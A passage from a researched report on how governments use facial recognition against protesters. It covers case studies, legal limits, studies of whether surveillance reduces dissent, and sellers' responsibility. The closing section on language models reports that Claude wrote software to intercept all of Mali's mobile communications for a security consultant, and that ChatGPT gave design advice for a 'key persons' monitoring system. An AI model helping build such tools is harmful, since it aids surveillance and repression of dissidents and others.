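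The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups have sued over the Minneapolis operation, and Cleland has joined a case about the treatment of observers. In January Judge Katherine Menendez ordered federal agents in Minnesota not to arrest or pepper-spray peaceful protesters and observers. Her order did not address face matching, and an appeals court suspended it later that month.

### Hungary and the West Bank

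In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attend a banned assembly, an offence punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints, or about €500. The government's main target was Budapest Pride. Well over 100,000 people marched that June despite a police ban, and in July the police announced that they would not take action against participants. Police could probably have used the software to identify thousands of them, but fining so many people and defending the fines in court would have been much harder.

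In the occupied West Bank, the authorities scan people whether or not they have protested. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Israeli soldiers photograph Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf. It also reported that a system called Red Wolf compares faces at checkpoints in Hebron with a database and shows soldiers whether to let the person through. Residents have to pass the checkpoint to get home, so they are listed before any protest. Privacy International includes Israel and the occupied territory, Brazil and the United Kingdom among its examples of the authoritarian use of facial recognition. The Israeli army says its surveillance in the West Bank is necessary for security.

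### Hong Kong

On 16 November 2026 Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, their network of street cameras, according to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026), an AFP report. SmartView began in 2024 and now has more than 10,000 cameras. The police plan to have about 60,000 by 2028. Cheng reported in *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year* that Joe Chow, the police commissioner, had said earlier in the year that the launch depended on settling legal and technical issues.

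At a briefing in early November, Hong Kong police emphasised using facial recognition to find suspects and missing people, especially those with dementia, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). During a trial in October, they found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half. After the launch, the force told the state newspaper Global Times that the network also protects national security and public order (Zhao, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, 2026). Those are much broader purposes in a city where, according to Biometric Update, police arrested more than 10,000 people over the 2019 pro-democracy protests.

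The police say that only a small number of trained officers may use the function, that a supervisor must approve each search and that the system logs every use. The supervisor must be at least an inspector, according to anoni.net's *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), a digest of local press reports. These rules might stop an officer from running a search for personal reasons, but they would not stop a political search that senior officers wanted, because the people who approve searches work for the same force.

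Police delete video after 31 days but keep facial recognition data for up to 180. According to anoni.net, press reports did not make clear whether the longer period covers only people whom officers have searched for or everyone who passes a camera. If it covers everyone, police could learn in June who had stood outside a courthouse in January, long after deleting the video. Otherwise, they would need to have chosen the person beforehand.

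The police say the city's privacy commissioner saw no legal problem with connecting shopping-centre cameras to the network, but anoni.net had found no public statement from the commissioner by 8 November. As of early December, the function had been running for less than three weeks, too short to know whether the police will use it on dissidents.

### Which limits worked?

| Place | What happened to protesters or observers | Main legal limit | Effect of the limit |
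|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Detained, some with the help of face matching | A constitutional right to privacy, with no judge overseeing searches | Did not prevent the arrests |
| Delhi, 2020 | 137 riot suspects arrested through face matching | Court rulings on Aadhaar biometrics | Police had other photographs to use |
| Delhi, 2026 | Detained from footage, by a student's account | No specific law on police face matching | None |
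| Minneapolis | Identified and perhaps listed; one match cited in a criminal complaint | Constitutional rights, enforced through lawsuits | One order on arrests and force, soon suspended |
| Budapest | Marched without being fined | An EU ban on most live matching by police | Untested |
| West Bank | Identified and listed at checkpoints | Military rule | None apparent |
| Hong Kong | No known case so far | Approval by a senior police officer | Too early to judge |

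Uganda's constitutional right to privacy did little for Ugandans. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice notes that Article 27 guarantees this right, but no judge oversees the camera system, so a protester could complain only after being arrested. In India, courts have barred police from getting biometric data from the Aadhaar database, but privacy researcher Srinivas Kodali told The Wire that police can still get people's photographs from banks and land offices.

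The EU's rule is the strictest of these. It has largely prohibited live face matching by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and identifying suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge must approve each use in advance. None of the exceptions covers identifying people for attending a Pride march. But the ban does not cover searches of recorded images, so Hungarian police could have run those after the march. The rule also does not apply in Kolkata, so a company from Barcelona can supply a system there that it could not legally run in Spain.

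Disclosure rules have worked better than most of the direct restrictions. A contract released under India's right-to-information law let The Wire compare the stated purposes of Innefu's software with its later use. In the FBI's case, the criminal complaint mentioned the match, so the defendant's lawyer can challenge it. Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow protester with the cardboard figure, had to persuade a court in Strasbourg that a match had taken place at all. Courts have very little to examine without disclosure, although it does not stop a search.

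Courts are also much slower than the software. Cleland lost her travel privileges in three days, but a lawsuit may take years. Even if a judge restores them, she will have spent that time wondering what else was in her file, and other volunteers may have decided to stay home.

Elections have not prevented governments from buying these systems or using them on protesters. In Uganda, the approaching vote was one reason for the crackdown, and Museveni was still president in 2026. Democratic senators asked ICE to suspend facial recognition in American cities, but months earlier President Donald Trump had signed a law raising the agency's annual budget from about $8 billion to $28 billion. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections.

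Even so, Minneapolis in 2026 was a far safer place to be recognised than Moscow in 2022. Cleland could tell reporters what had happened, find a lawyer and sue the government that had identified her, whereas people who sued over Sfera in Russian courts lost every case that OVD-Info knew of. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the law, because ICE had been using these tools near protests for only a short time. In Budapest, the size of the crowd may have protected the marchers more than any rule did, and a person protesting alone would not have that protection.

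## Does this surveillance reduce dissent?

Police in Moscow, Delhi and Kampala have used these systems to find protesters, but the governments that buy them presumably also want fewer protests. Arrest figures can't show whether the systems reduce protest, because arrests may rise when the software works well or when more people protest. Studies that tried to measure the effect on protest itself, mostly in China, suggest that facial recognition reduces local unrest there, though nobody has established by how much.

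### Three different effects

Police may use surveillance to remove organisers, preventing protests that many people would have attended. They may deter people who have never been arrested but now expect to be. Or they may arrest more selectively, picking out the most committed opponents and leaving bystanders alone.

| Effect | Data that would show it | What else might explain the data |
|---|---|---|
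| Removing organisers | Protests become rarer after police detain organisers, while other people remain as willing to protest as before | The grievance has gone away |
| Deterring others | People who expect police to identify them attend less often than similar people who do not | Fear of police violence, with or without cameras |
| More selective arrests | Organisers make up a larger share of the people arrested, and police detain fewer bystanders | Police have changed whom they call an organiser |

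These effects can work against each other. If students learn that police only come for whoever brought the loudspeaker, the others may feel safer at a march. One person can also experience more than one effect. Luba Krutenko, the architect whom Moscow police stopped on Victory Day, could not have protested while they held her, and she later left Russia. Either her detention or her departure would lower a count of protesters by one.

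### Matching police contracts to local unrest

The most detailed study is *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and assigned each to a prefecture, the level of government between county and province. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial recognition. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of these contracts. One, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

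Purchases tended to follow unrest. After a quarter with about 18 more episodes of unrest than usual (one standard deviation), a prefecture's police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs. These patterns suggest that the police meant to use what they had bought.

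It is much harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most software may also have the most protests, even if the software works. The economists used variation in the weather to address this problem.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest led to less of it where the police already owned a lot of facial recognition. Weather was useful for this test because the police can't control it, and when people are protesting in several cities on the same day, a thunderstorm may keep them indoors in one prefecture while the sky is clear in another. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors from 18 weather measurements, which left the researchers less freedom to choose the ones that suited their argument. Thunder on days with unrest elsewhere in China was among the strongest predictors.

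Each additional standard deviation of police facial recognition software cut the effect of protest-favoring weather by about a quarter. If such weather would normally bring four extra incidents, a prefecture with one standard deviation more software would have three. The effect fell by about half where the police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no measurable difference, perhaps because footage of a crowd is of limited use to police who can't identify the people in it.

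### How far to trust the weather

The method assumes that weather affects police purchases only by causing unrest. A flood could violate this assumption by draining the local budget, but the results barely changed when the economists accounted for local income and government revenue. They also found that weather by itself did not predict purchases.

Weather by itself did not strongly predict unrest. The method works only when weather is combined with unrest elsewhere in the country, which may create another problem. A stormy coastal prefecture differs from a dry inland one in many ways, and its officials might react differently to a national wave of protest regardless of the weather at the time.

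The weather-based estimate of how much unrest increases purchases also depends on how a computer randomly divides the data. The published figure is 0.38 standard deviations, but the median of 100 random divisions was 0.24, close to the 0.20 that the economists found without using weather. Unrest still appears to increase purchases, but probably by less than the published figure implies.

The finding that the software works has a more serious weakness, which is that the amount of software each prefecture owned was not random, unlike the weather. A prefecture that bought a lot of it may also have had a more energetic police chief or more informers. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not weaken the link between weather and unrest, so a general enthusiasm for technology is an unlikely cause. The result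 changed little when they accounted for police hiring, and local leaders' prospects of promotion did not explain it.

Closer human supervision could also explain a fall in dissent after a city buys surveillance software. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes neighbourhood agents in China who regularly visit people considered a threat to stability and must deal with any sign of collective action before it grows, or lose points and pay. If a city recruited more of these agents while it was buying software, estimates of the software's effect would include some of the agents' effect.

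News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest. Police with better technology might be better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make weather appear to matter less even if just as many people were protesting. The economists reply that China's censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results were similar for protests, public demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, since protests made up only about a quarter of the episodes.

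Even if every assumption holds, the size of the effect is very uncertain. With all controls included, the software reduced the effect of protest weather by an estimated 28 per cent, but the usual margin of error runs from about 2 to 54 per cent. In average weather, owning more software made almost no difference to estimated unrest, possibly because police had bought it where trouble was most likely. Researchers therefore cannot use the study to work out how many protests the software prevented in total. The economists do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

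### Organisers, passers-by and political prisoners

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, comes closest to separating deterrence from the removal of organisers. It compares the locations of 136,330 protests in China with those of surveillance cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest within 200 metres, but there were signs that some of it had moved 200 to 400 metres away. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests overall.

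One study found fewer protests in cities whose authorities had bought facial recognition, especially if those cities also had many cameras. The researchers conclude that cameras make people careful about where they stand, whereas facial recognition lets police stop organisers before a protest grows. That would explain why both this study and *AI-tocracy* found little overall effect from cameras alone. But facial recognition could also reduce protests by deterring people who know that the police can identify them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know whom the police detained and when.

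The political scientist Xu presents some data on this question in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020). He theorizes that a government that can't identify its most determined opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with welfare and public services. If surveillance reveals who the opponents are, he argues, locking them up is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield police databases, which reached some counties earlier than others. Counties that had the first phase by 2005 later spent 4 to 12 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so the extra security spending does not fully explain it.

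The second phase brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. These counties then detained, on average, about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, a large increase given that the average county detained only 0.13. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents they wanted, or that people had learned to hide.

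These results fit the theory that governments replace public spending with targeted repression. They are weaker evidence about facial recognition, because the spending figures end in 2007 and the list of prisoners ends in 2017, when most police forces had barely begun to use it. The early counties may also have been unusual, because they belonged to about 40 prefectures that won a ministry award for completing the system well. Keen police forces might have spent more anyway, although spending had followed similar trends in the early counties and the others before 2005.

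A rise in the number of political prisoners also does not prove that arrests became more selective. Xu would need to know how many fewer bystanders the police were arresting, and his list would miss most people released after a night in a cell. He did not measure whether protests became rarer.

### Do people stay at home?

Researchers can test deterrence more directly by reminding some people of surveillance and comparing their behaviour with that of others. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in November 2023 on 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where security forces had killed hundreds during mass protests the year before. Before asking about politics, Karpa told a randomly chosen group that the government might be able to see what they did online. The reminder lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by about three percentage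 points.

The effect was about six points among people who followed foreign media and less than one point among everyone else. Karpa thinks better-informed people have a clearer idea of which opinions are dangerous to express. If the same is true of protests, surveillance may deter the people most likely to know about one. It may also be easier to frighten people than to reassure them, since telling respondents that their answers were encrypted made no difference.

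The three-point difference may understate the effect of living under surveillance, since the people who got no reminder already knew they were being watched. It may also overstate the effect on protest, because people lose nothing by skipping a survey question, while someone who stays away from a protest gives up a chance to change something they care about. The experiment also concerned online monitoring rather than cameras.

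Evidence from China addresses the question more directly. In a talk announced by Rutgers (2022), Xu described an experiment in which both digital surveillance and human informers deterred people from taking part in politics. He checked the result against a national survey and events after the 2015 Tianjin chemical explosion. But deterrence may wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in daily life until they get used to it and reassess the risk. If so, police would have to keep acting on camera footage for people to go on fearing surveillance.

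None of these researchers followed people to a real protest, and with good reason, since sending volunteers to a demonstration in an authoritarian country could land them in prison. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* concedes that there may not yet be extensive evidence of how these tools affect protesters in general. It is reasonable to believe that facial recognition keeps some people at home, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

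### The protests that happened anyway

In November 2022 a fire killed at least ten people in a block of flats in Ürümqi, and many Chinese people blamed pandemic restrictions for trapping the victims. Crowds protested in Ürümqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and then in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023), a study of online discussion in China in 2022, points out that the protests had more than one cause. Iranians protested across the country in 2022 and again in the winter of 2025–26, after their security agencies had bought FindFace.

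These protests show that the technology does not make mass protest impossible, even in Xinjiang. They are evidence against the most alarming predictions, such as a warning quoted in The Diplomat (2021) that China's exports of surveillance technology could prevent billions of people "from ever securing any measure of political freedom".

Surveillance may still make protest rarer or smaller. Nobody knows how many people would have marched in Shanghai if they had not expected the police to identify them. *AI-tocracy* estimates that a prefecture with one standard deviation more software than another has a quarter less of the extra unrest that protest weather brings, so even if the estimate is exactly right, most of that unrest remains. Large protests are also the cases in which prevention failed. If police stop a protest by detaining its organisers the night before, there may be no news report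 of it.

Facial recognition probably works better against small protests than large ones. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* warns that people can no longer rely on being in a group too large to arrest. That is true of a few hundred people, whom police can identify from video and visit one by one, but police still need officers to make the arrests. If they can find and detain 500 people after a protest, someone in a crowd of 1,000 has a one in two chance of arrest, compared with one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000.

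Removing organisers does less to prevent protests that form without them. After the Ürümqi fire, people across China were angry about the same thing in the same week and did not need a leader to bring them out. Software that looks for known activists would have missed many of the protesters, though police could search for them afterwards.

Iran is a poor test of whether this surveillance reduces dissent, because its largest known contract for live facial matching covered few cameras. Even if Iran has had no large protests since January 2026, that could be because security forces killed thousands of people, not because the software works. In China, the protests may have ended because the government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, which removed the protesters' main grievance.

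Surveillance might even increase dissent by making people angrier. The Diplomat considers the case that it will backfire on China's leaders as compelling as the case that it will keep them in power, and does not say which is right. There is some evidence of resentment elsewhere. *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) reports experiments in Russia, Turkey, Germany, Estonia and the United States, in which people supported digital government systems less when they knew how the state could misuse them. But people who dislike a system do not necessarily protest against it, and they may also be afraid of it.

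### What the suppliers gained, and what they sold abroad

Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues compared firms before and after their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Over the next two years, such a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of these extra products were for commercial customers such as shops. The contracts brought in money and gave firms access to police data, including video from street cameras, that they could use to train their software.

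The economists counted products without measuring their quality, although they got similar results when they left out minor updates. They also found that police contracts in calm prefectures led to roughly as much commercial software as contracts in prefectures with protests. The firms seem to have benefited from working for the police whether or not the police were responding to protests.

Firms that won police contracts after unrest were also about three times as likely to begin exporting as firms that won other government contracts in similar places. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same group (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China's surveillance AI was more likely than its other advanced technology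 exports to go to autocracies and weak democracies, which was not true of American surveillance AI.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, their chance of buying that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher, though this result was borderline statistically significant. Mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest.

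The evidence is fairly good on why some governments buy the technology, but not on what happens afterward. Elections became less free and fair in the countries that bought more from China during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues say the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's wish for more control. These governments also tended to import more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies with above-median purchases during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

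The deals vary widely and include a German security system for a bridge. The economists found them mainly through company announcements and news reports, so they would probably have missed a secret purchase like Iran's.

### Would it work the same way elsewhere?

Chinese surveillance technology may reduce dissent less in other countries than it does in China, because buyers lack China's policing network. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) predicts a real improvement in authoritarian buyers' surveillance, but attributes China's own strength to the combination of technology and the Communist Party's organisation. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* likewise argues that the effects depend on a country's existing institutions and the strength of its civil society. Uganda's police have cameras in Kampala but nothing like China's neighbourhood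 agents. If those agents produced much of the effect that *AI-tocracy* attributes to software, the effect in Uganda should be smaller.

The effect could also be larger elsewhere. Chinese police had other ways of finding people long before they bought facial recognition, so the software may have added relatively little. In a country with poor records and a small police force, the same product might let police identify people they could never have found before. It isn't possible to tell from the Chinese results which is more likely, and those results mostly concern local unrest rather than national uprisings like Iran's.

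Russia would be the obvious place for a similar study, because NtechLab's software spread across its regions in stages between 2021 and 2023. Researchers could compare protests in regions that got it early with protests in regions that got it later. But Russia invaded Ukraine in the middle of that period and made it a crime to "discredit" the army, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of the fear of prison.

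## Is the targeting of dissidents a misuse of the product or its intended use?

Police have used these systems to find protesters, petitioners and reporters. Sellers who hear about this usually call it misuse, but whether it is depends on the seller. Police in Xinjiang who detained somebody flagged by the IJOP were using the Chinese platform much as its developers intended, though they may have been misusing the American processor in the computer.

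### Four positions

IBM puts the responsibility on the buyer. It told Kang that if anyone is abusing its older systems today, "the misuse is entirely outside of IBM's control". Cisco's defence, that it legally exported off-the-shelf goods, rests on the same idea. Few people would blame a van's maker because police used the van to take protesters away. Liu Yuliang, the civil servant who had to help arrest a young police officer in Xinjiang, has nothing to sell but takes a similar view. He said that the technology "has no emotions" but becomes "a tool for evil" under a government that does not respect the law. If he is right, a seller's most important decision is whom to sell to, and IBM chose to sell to China's police.

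The Xinjiang government told Kang that there is "absolutely no such thing" as large-scale human rights violations in the region and that its surveillance prevents terrorism. By this account, the police used the systems for the purpose they bought them for. That is awkward for IBM, because its customer does not accept that it misused anything. The government and its harshest critics therefore largely agree on the purpose of the systems but disagree about whether the detainees were dangerous. The Aksu list is strong evidence against the government on this question, since officials accused only about 2 per cent of the people on it of extremist conduct of their own.

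Others hold sellers responsible for whatever they could have foreseen. Katie Shay, then a lawyer at Cisco, took a similar position in February 2025, when she told a conference that companies are responsible for understanding how customers might misuse their technology for surveillance and censorship. She also said that Cisco disputes the allegations about its involvement. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital repression, base a similar demand on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. According to anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), the principles require companies to address human rights harms they are involved in.

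A seller can foresee almost any use of its product if the use is described loosely enough. Police officers in Beijing carry Motorola walkie-talkies, and Motorola could easily have guessed that some officers would use them while detaining a petitioner. A test based on what the seller could foresee is therefore useful only if it also considers how likely and how serious the harm was, and what the seller could have done about it.

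The harshest critics say that developers built these products for repression. Ingrid Turinawe, the Ugandan opposition leader, said this of her country's Huawei cameras before police used them on the 2020 protesters. The description is fair for software that sends an alert when it detects a Uyghur face. It fits the wider industry less well, because American companies were already selling their own government systems to prevent crime and terrorism when they saw the same opportunity in China. Wang, a former police official in Xinjiang who gave only his surname, told Kang that "these concepts all came from the West". It may still be terrible to sell police in Xinjiang a product designed for police in a democracy, but its designers did not necessarily have Xinjiang in mind.

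### Whose purpose?

People who argue about misuse are often answering different questions. They may be asking what the designer intended, what the seller knew, what the buyer wanted, or how officers use the system.

The police analysis software i2 was designed to help investigators prevent "terrorist threats". IBM, which later bought it, knew that its reseller Landasoft would be selling it to Chinese police. Officials in Xinjiang wanted files on everyone they considered suspicious, along with their relatives. If the design alone determines the intended use, Landasoft and the police misused i2, but if the buyer's aims determine it, the software did more or less what the customer had ordered.

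Some effects of these systems may have been unplanned. Parida Qabylqai, the pharmacist whom the IJOP flagged, told Kang that camp staff said they owed her no explanation because the platform had listed her. The list was meant to tell officials whom to question, but the staff used it in place of a reason. Sellers may have contributed to this without holding any view about Uyghurs. Nureli Abliz, the former government engineer, said technology companies had told the government their software was perfect. If they did, they share some of the blame for officers who believed it.

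Whether targeting dissidents is an intended use also depends on the buyer's laws. Many sellers say that their products are for law enforcement, which does not rule out use against peaceful protesters. Nikolay Glukhin, for example, broke Russian law when he carried a cardboard figure through the metro without giving notice. A company that agrees to help police catch offenders in a country where peaceful protest is an offence has agreed to help them catch protesters, unless the contract makes an exception.

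### A test based on observable facts

Outsiders cannot read a designer's mind, but six kinds of evidence can help them judge.

The most informative evidence that a developer intended a product to target dissidents is a function with no other plausible purpose. One test is whether an ordinary detective would miss the function if the developer removed it. A detective investigating a murder would miss face search, but would have no use for a form that records who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Customisation is nearly as informative, because a developer has to learn what the buyer wants before adapting the product.

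Sales material shows what the seller thought the customer wanted. A contract can define a use as misuse, for example by forbidding searches for peaceful protesters, but the seller gets very little credit for such a clause if it never checks whether the customer obeys it. If the seller keeps supporting the customer after abuses have become public, that is strong evidence against its claim that it did not know.

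A seller's power to cut off service shows what it could have done, but is not evidence of what it intended. A company that can stop a service but keeps running it is making a choice every month, unlike one that sold a hard drive ten years ago.

Long supply chains make it easy for every company to say that somebody else had this power. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper mainly about military AI, calls this "organized irresponsibility". It argues that institutions should have a protected right to refuse a transfer once somebody has identified a credible risk, including surveillance misuse. In its simple model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where n is the number of organisations in the chain and α is the chance that each additional one coordinates with the rest. With six organisations and α at 0.95, the share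 is about 13 per cent. That value of α is the paper's own assumption, so the figure illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

| Evidence | IJOP | i2 | FindFace in Iran | Sfera | A general-purpose chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with no other plausible purpose | Yes, such as forms on religious donations | None known | None known; "interaction tracking" has ordinary police uses | None known; it looks for whoever is on the list | None |
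| Customised for the buyer | Yes | By Landasoft, in its own copy | Unclear | Yes, for Moscow's metro | Usually not, but Nvidia and Intel helped Chinese camera makers add AI |
| Sales material | The developer promised to predict terrorism | IBM promoted its analysis of Chinese social media | Speed and accuracy, with a video from a Tehran metro station | Little published | Mostly performance; some posts named surveillance customers |
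| Contract terms | No known limit on targets | IBM licensed Landasoft to sell to police | No time limit and no known limit on targets | A decree required metro cameras to detect "target persons" | Sales often go through distributors |
| Support after abuses were known | Yes | IBM says it dropped Landasoft in 2014, but it promoted i2 to other Chinese police in 2018 | No published contract after 2022 | Police still match faces in the metro; who maintains the software is unclear | Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but resellers did not |
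| Power to cut off service | The state owns the developer | Over i2, but not over Landasoft's copy | Perhaps over updates | Developers could withhold updates | Over future sales only |
| Intended use or misuse? | Intended | Police use intended; Xinjiang detentions intended by Landasoft, unclear for IBM | Use by security agencies intended by the reseller; no clear answer on protesters | Finding listed people intended; no clear answer on protesters for the software's developers | Depends on the seller's dealings, not on the chip |

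The IJOP is the easiest case to classify. Most of the evidence suggests that the police used it as intended, and its developer belongs to the same state as the police, so there was no independent seller whose wishes they could have ignored.

FindFace in Iran is a much harder case to judge. Each of its known functions would help a detective looking for a murderer, and the contracts specify numbers of cameras and faces but not whose faces they are. The best evidence of its purpose is therefore the customer's identity. Kama's records show that the Revolutionary Guards and the Intelligence Ministry used the software, so Kama knew it was supplying agencies that routinely hunt dissidents. NtechLab authorised the Iranian partner, but the published documents don't show whether it knew who was behind the front company that bought the licences. The same contract could therefore be evidence that the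 reseller intended the software to be used against dissidents, without showing whether the developer did.

Sfera is hard to classify because the software finds people on a list, but police decide who goes on it. Moscow bought a system for finding "target persons", and police used it for that purpose. NtechLab and VisionLabs could say that they did not intend it to target protesters. This was a reasonable defense when the metro first tested the system, but it became much less convincing after Reuters and OVD-Info had published hundreds of cases, at least for any company still sending updates.

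The test also favours secretive sellers, because a company that discusses controlling "key persons" only in private conversation leaves no evidence, unlike one that boasts about it. Several cells in the table are marked "unclear" or "none known" because nobody has leaked the relevant documents, so those entries should not count in the seller's favour.

There is also no formula for weighing conflicting evidence about a product's intended use. Suppose a developer forbids political searches in its contract, but its salesman promises the police that they can find protest organisers. The search is then a misuse under the contract, even though the salesman presented it as an intended use. Most people would probably believe the salesman, because he was telling the police what they would get for their money. But in a company with thousands of employees, a cautious legal department could have written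 the ban sincerely while a reckless salesman promised otherwise.

### Choices made after the sale

The test applies mostly to sellers, but others can turn an ordinary system into a repressive one. Sania and colleagues traced six systems through ten stages, from the original idea and public justification to procurement, design, testing, launch, oversight and current state. The systems were the IJOP, Sfera, Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck model for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza.

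Researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same features in both, in different combinations. They concluded that the results came from choices by developers, administrators and users.

Developers decided what the software would recognise and what it would learn from. Cameras that feed the IJOP ran algorithms for detecting Uyghurs, and the developers of Sfera's software reportedly trained it partly on data from a phone app that people used to expose strangers' identities. Administrators linked databases unrelated to policing, including passport records in Moscow and second-hand car records in Xinjiang. Russian lawmakers exempted police and security agencies from the limits in a 2022 law on biometric data.

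Users ignored formal safeguards. American police have to record why they are searching Flock's number-plate data, but investigators found entries so vague that nobody could audit them. Israel's military says analysts check each target against international law, but according to investigative reports, some spent 20 seconds on a target and confirmed only that he was male. Sania and colleagues call such procedures "symbolic safeguards" because they make a system look accountable without restraining anyone.

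The study shows that a developer's good intentions may matter little. A box for the officer's reason does not protect a protester if the officer can type "investigation" and carry on. Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that governments will find new uses for their systems, and to build in technical limits that officers cannot simply skip.

Six systems from six countries are too few to show that the type of government makes little difference. With only one system per country, it is impossible to separate the effect of living in the Netherlands from the effect of using a welfare model instead of a military one. The researchers also recorded only whether a feature was present, not how much of it there was, so their category of "widespread data integration" covers both a British police van and the IJOP. They say that the findings do not generalise to all AI systems.

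The study also selected systems with plenty of public information in English, most of it gathered in July and August 2025. Scandals attract journalists, so this method tends to select systems that have gone wrong. The information was thinnest on design and testing, the stages that would reveal most about what developers wanted. The study is therefore better evidence about what police and officials did with these systems than about why companies built them, even though its subtitle refers to authoritarianism "by design".

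Sources differ on Sfera's original purpose. Sania and colleagues treat it as a fare-payment system that the authorities later used against dissidents, which would make it a clear case of repurposing. Other accounts suggest it was separate from the Face Pay fare system, in which case it was a tool for finding people from the start.

A more serious limitation is that the study leaves for later work the features that might prevent abuse, such as audits, courts and a free press. A study of dangerous features alone will find them in many countries, but it may not explain why they do more harm in some than in others. Amsterdam's officials hired outside evaluators, learned that SlimmeCheck was biased and worked worse than the existing method, and scrapped it. It is the only one of the six that a government is known to have formally shut down. Nobody has published the results of the IJOP's pilot.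 A follow-up that compared restraints as carefully as this study compared dangers might well find that the type of government matters a great deal.

### Language models

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the hardest case for the test because their developers have no particular use in mind but can have more control over use than almost any other company in the supply chain. The models are at least as general-purpose as chips. The same model can help a student write an essay and help a police contractor plan how to track Uyghurs. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can read requests, refuse individual ones and close a customer's account.

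OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its first surveillance case in February 2025. The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025) reports that the users, probably in China, had asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for software that monitors social media. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*, they claimed to have used the software to report on protests in the West as they happened.

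That October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described a user, probably connected to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when certain people travelled. The proposal did not define "high-risk". The user did not ask for help building the tool, and OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had built it. Another user asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names.

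A warning system for Uyghur travellers would fail the test's first question because an ordinary detective has no use for one. The user asked ChatGPT to improve a proposal for the system, as thousands of businesses do with their own proposals every day. The planned system was therefore intended for repression, and using ChatGPT to plan it was a misuse of ChatGPT.

Each request can also be innocent on its own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but suggested no way to collect the posts. Any company that keeps customer records could have used the same advice, but it would still have helped the system's designers somewhat.

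Anthropic found that some users of its AI model, Claude, had gone much further than writing proposals. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. A single consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a platform that could intercept communications on all of the country's mobile networks and compile files on people. Claude wrote the software but did not analyse the files.

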